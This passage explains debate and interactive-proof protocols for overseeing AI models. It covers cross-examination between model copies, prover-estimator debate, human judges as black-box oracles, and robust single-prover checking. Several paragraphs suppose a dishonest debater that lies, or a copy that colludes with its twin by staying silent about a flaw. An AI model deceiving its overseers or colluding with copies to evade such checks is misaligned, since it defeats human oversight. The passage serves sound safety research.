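A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that if two copies raced to solve separate puzzles, each would work on its own and would not learn what the other had found, even if it could see the other's thoughts. The reply was that the debaters should share *activations*, the numbers the network computes internally as it reads and writes, as well as weights. Both debaters would then be outputs of one running model, or one output consulted twice. Irving and colleagues had already suggested giving each debater the other's past activations, which they thought would make deliberate lies easy to discover, if not to refute. The person replying conceded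 that much about this was uncertain.

The objection is right about weights, but a copy's answers also depend on its context and seed, which an opponent doesn't get from having the same weights. The honest debater can't always make up for this by asking questions. To choose the correct half, it needs to know whether $S_k$ at the halfway point is right everywhere. If only one of an enormous number of bits is wrong, finding it could take about as many questions as there are bits. So the step up to NEXP needs a debater that can work out the opponent's answers for itself.

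Barnes and colleagues point out that mutual knowledge also makes a debater want to be unpredictable to its opponent while remaining consistent with earlier copies of itself. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies and a team loses if its members choose different moves. A team that always plays rock loses to one that has worked this out, but teammates who choose at random pick different moves two thirds of the time. Barnes and colleagues think this game has no equilibrium. However, random choice is stable if players can only change their own moves, though two teammates would do better by switching to rock together.

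A random seed known only to one team would let its members make the same random choice, which would solve the problem in rock-paper-scissors. In a debate, however, such a seed would also prevent the honest debater from predicting the dishonest one's answers, which it needs to do.

The honest debater may also be unable to find the mistake, even if it knows its opponent well. Suppose an argument has about a million steps, eight of them wrong, and neither debater knows which. If the honest debater repeatedly splits the argument in half and picks a half at random, it ends up at a wrong step in about one in 131,000 debates. Using a copy as the opponent does little to help, because copies tend to miss the same mistakes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) tries to change the rules so that debaters gain nothing from such arguments. One debater breaks its claim into parts and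 the other assigns each part a probability, so the second debater doesn't have to find the exact flaw. According to Buhl and colleagues, this works only if small changes in those probabilities don't change the final answer.

### When one prover knows the other's strategy

The idea that an opponent's knowledge can help a verifier predates debate between models. Kiwi, Lund and colleagues (1995), in *Alternation in Interaction*, imagine a Democrat and a Republican trying to persuade an undecided voter. The Republican has stolen the Democrat's briefing book and knows how the Democrat will answer any question. If the voter can talk to each in private, she can decide any problem in NEXP.

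The construction starts from an ordinary two-prover proof, in which isolated provers answer a pair of questions. A *defender* fixes an answer to every question either prover might get, and a *challenger* knows all these answers. The verifier draws a pair of questions, asks the defender one of them at random, and asks the challenger what the defender would say to both. If the challenger misreports the answer the defender gave, the verifier accepts the claim. Otherwise, it applies the original test to the two answers the challenger reported.

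If the claim is true, the defender's answers would pass, so the challenger has to misreport at least one of them to get the claim rejected. It doesn't know which question the defender received, so it is caught at least half the time. If the claim is false, the challenger reports both answers truthfully, and the claim passes no more often than in the original proof. The original proof needs an error well below one half, but a single round of the triangle game has an error of 5/6. Kiwi and colleagues then run many rounds at once, with a modified acceptance rule, to make both kinds of error small.

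The result depends on the defender's strategy being fixed. Kiwi and colleagues also considered provers who toss private coins, so that the challenger knows only how likely each answer is. They analysed a restricted version in which the verifier uses few random bits and the answers are very short. This version covers NP when strategies are fixed, but only P, the problems that a fast program can solve alone, when the provers toss private coins. It covers only P in that case because the verifier can calculate the outcome of the contest itself by solving a set of linear equations and inequalities.

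A model copy's strategy consists of its weights, context and seed. An operator who wants one copy to challenge another in this way should therefore fix the defender's context and seed before questioning begins and give both to the challenger. In contrast, when provers cooperate, private coins do not change the power of their proofs.

### A human judge as an oracle

Cooperating provers can establish everything in NEXP, but this theorem, MIP = NEXP, applies to claims about computations that are written out in full. Many claims about a model's work depend on human judgement, which is a reason to use competing provers.

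Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a long contract, whose correctness depends on how people would read each passage. The verifier can ask a person about a passage, but nobody can write that person's judgment as a formula. In complexity theory, a person consulted this way is an oracle, or black box.

The standard proofs fail at this point. They turn a logical formula into a polynomial, for example by replacing "$x$ and $y$" with $xy$, and then evaluate it at numbers other than 0 and 1, such as 17. This exposes lies because two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. A person can say whether a clause is fair, but every bit of a clause is 0 or 1, so the person can't supply the values the proofs need at other numbers. With some black boxes, the theorems themselves are false, including IP = PSPACE, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention, and MIP = NEXP. Existing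 multi-prover protocols remain sound, but some claims that involve the black box no longer have a protocol that can prove them.

Competing debaters don't need the polynomials. In the formula with $\exists x\,\forall y$, they pick specific statements $x$ and $y$, and the judge has to evaluate only that case, asking a person if necessary.

| What the verifier can check | If the computation is written out in full | If it includes calls to a black box |
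|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One untrusted prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two isolated provers, who may cooperate | Two competing provers with cross-examination |

*How to Avoid Debate* quotes the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team as saying that a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it still holds with such black boxes. By that standard, the operator has to give up the protection against cooperating copies to use human judgement.

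Debate can make checking a computation more efficient. For a computation that takes $T$ steps and $S$ units of memory, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a debate protocol in which the honest side does work proportional to $T\log T$, the verifier does work proportional to $S\log T$, and the number of human judgements does not depend on the computation's length. After training, the debate runs without people. The operator trusts the first model's output unless the second points out a flaw, so a second copy could cooperate with the first by staying silent.

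### Using one prover instead

*How to Avoid Debate* objects to three assumptions behind debate: that the models have proper incentives to argue against each other, that they have equal abilities, and that one of them is truthful. Copies largely satisfy the assumption of equal abilities, but they don't guarantee that one model is truthful, since weights that make one copy lie may make the other lie too. Using a single prover avoids the risk that opponents will cooperate.

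A single prover can't replace debate for every computation. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no interactive proof with one prover works for all computations that use a black box. For example, suppose a computation determines whether the number of "yes" answers among a million human judgements is odd or even. One false answer reverses the result, so a verifier with one prover would have to check practically all of them.

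Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore look at two special cases. In one, the computation is *robust*, meaning that the result stays the same if a small share of the judgements change. The prover supplies the judgements and the verifier checks a random sample. If up to 1% of the judgements can be wrong without affecting the result, a sample of 300 has at least a 95% chance of catching an error when more than 1% are wrong. The verifier also has to make sure that the prover asked the right questions, which is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. In that case, the prover has to send short checksums of its questions and answers at the start, so that it can't adjust them during the proof.

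In the other case, the black box is itself a low-degree polynomial, so the verifier can evaluate it at 17 and needs only one query. An operator can convert a database into this form but can't do the same with a person. This version is secure only against provers with limited computing power.

Chen, Kalai and Xi argue that robustness is a natural requirement where people are involved, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every one of their answers doesn't mean much. An operator can add robustness by rephrasing questions or asking several people. Contracts are a difficult case for this argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, and a random sample of 300 passages from a contract with 10,000 would miss a single bad one 97% of the time. An opponent trying to win a debate would show the judge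 that passage directly.
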